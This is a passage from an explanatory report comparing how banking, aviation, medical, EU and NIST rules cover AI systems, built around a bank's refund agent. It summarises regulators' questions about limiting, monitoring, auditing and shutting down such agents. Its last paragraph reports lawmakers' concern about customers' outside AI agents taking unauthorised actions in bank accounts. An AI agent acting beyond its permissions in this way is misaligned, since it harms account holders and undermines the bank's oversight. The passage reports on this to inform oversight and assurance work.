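Existing consumer law still applies to what the AI does. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework mentions hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies. After an error, the bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have someone independently check that it has put things right. The bank must therefore be able to search the assistant's past answers for a particular false statement, because a random sample is enough to estimate an error rate but not to find every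 customer who was told the wrong fee.

The questions regulators ask in practice are close to the subclaims in the refund case. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, reports, citing people familiar with the inquiries, that the three federal agencies ask banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they monitor and approve actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they can shut it down.

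### Aviation, medicine, the EU and NIST

Other authorities set the scope of their rules by how a system learns, what it is used for or which company supplies it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. An applicant must define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, and demonstrate that the trained model performs well enough on new data. This approach is similar to AMLAS and works for a model that recognises a runway. The guidance was written for supervised and unsupervised learning, so it is not obvious how an agent that runs on a bought-in language model could meet it.

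The FDA first considers a product's intended use. Software that diagnoses or treats disease can be a medical device whether it contains a classifier or a language model. The maker has to provide evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. For a classifier, this evidence might be recall and precision on patients from several hospitals. Evidence is harder to produce for a system that answers any medical question, because the intended use has no clear boundary and testers cannot sample from it. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms may not count as a device.

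The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Al-Refai and colleagues also point to its emphasis on transparency. The Act counts judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so these requirements would probably not apply to a European bank's fraud classifier.

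The developer of a general-purpose model must give regulators and business customers technical information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests. These duties cover the model but not the tools and permissions a bank later gives it.

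If the refund agent were used in Europe, its model's developer would have obligations, but settling card disputes is not obviously one of the high-risk uses. If the bank also let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness and raise their overdraft limits, the agent would probably become high-risk, even though its model had not changed.

NIST's work is voluntary and depends less on categories of system. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 draft, TEVV-Athlon, which has four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations for the context, apply the measurements and question the resulting evidence. The bank could use this process for all three of its systems. The last stage resembles recording doubts in an assurance case.

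| Rules or guidance | What decides coverage | Main evidence | Position of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, April 2026 | Type of model | Sound design, results compared with outcomes, monitoring | Excluded |
| OCC, November 2026 | Consequences and autonomy | Limits on actions, oversight, tests, logs | Covered, without binding standards |
| EASA, 2024 | How the model learns and how it works with people | Data that cover the operating conditions, performance on new data | No obvious route for a similar agent in aviation |
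| FDA | Intended medical use | Safety and effectiveness for that use | Outside, though a medical agent could be a device |
| EU AI Act | Listed uses; separately, general-purpose models | Risk management, documentation, logs and oversight; model evaluations | Duties for the model's developer, but probably no high-risk duties |
| NIST draft, 2026 | The user's choice | Evaluations designed for the context | Suitable, but voluntary |

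Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification for agents, like that in aviation and car safety, where a more dangerous failure requires stronger evidence. The OCC's tiers follow the same principle but don't specify the evidence. Fixed requirements would make it easier for a bank to know when it has done enough. But they could go out of date quickly, and a certificate would need rules on which changes to the agent cancel it.

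Customers' own AI agents are another gap. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC identifies "channel risk" from outside AI agents that interact with banks, and FedScoop reports that lawmakers are concerned about such agents taking unauthorised actions in people's accounts. The bank can't test an agent the customer has chosen, and it may not know which model or version the agent runs on. It can limit what any outside software may do in an account and ask the customer to confirm large payments. But if a customer's agent disputes a charge and the bank's agent refunds it, the bank's assurance case covers only the bank's agent.
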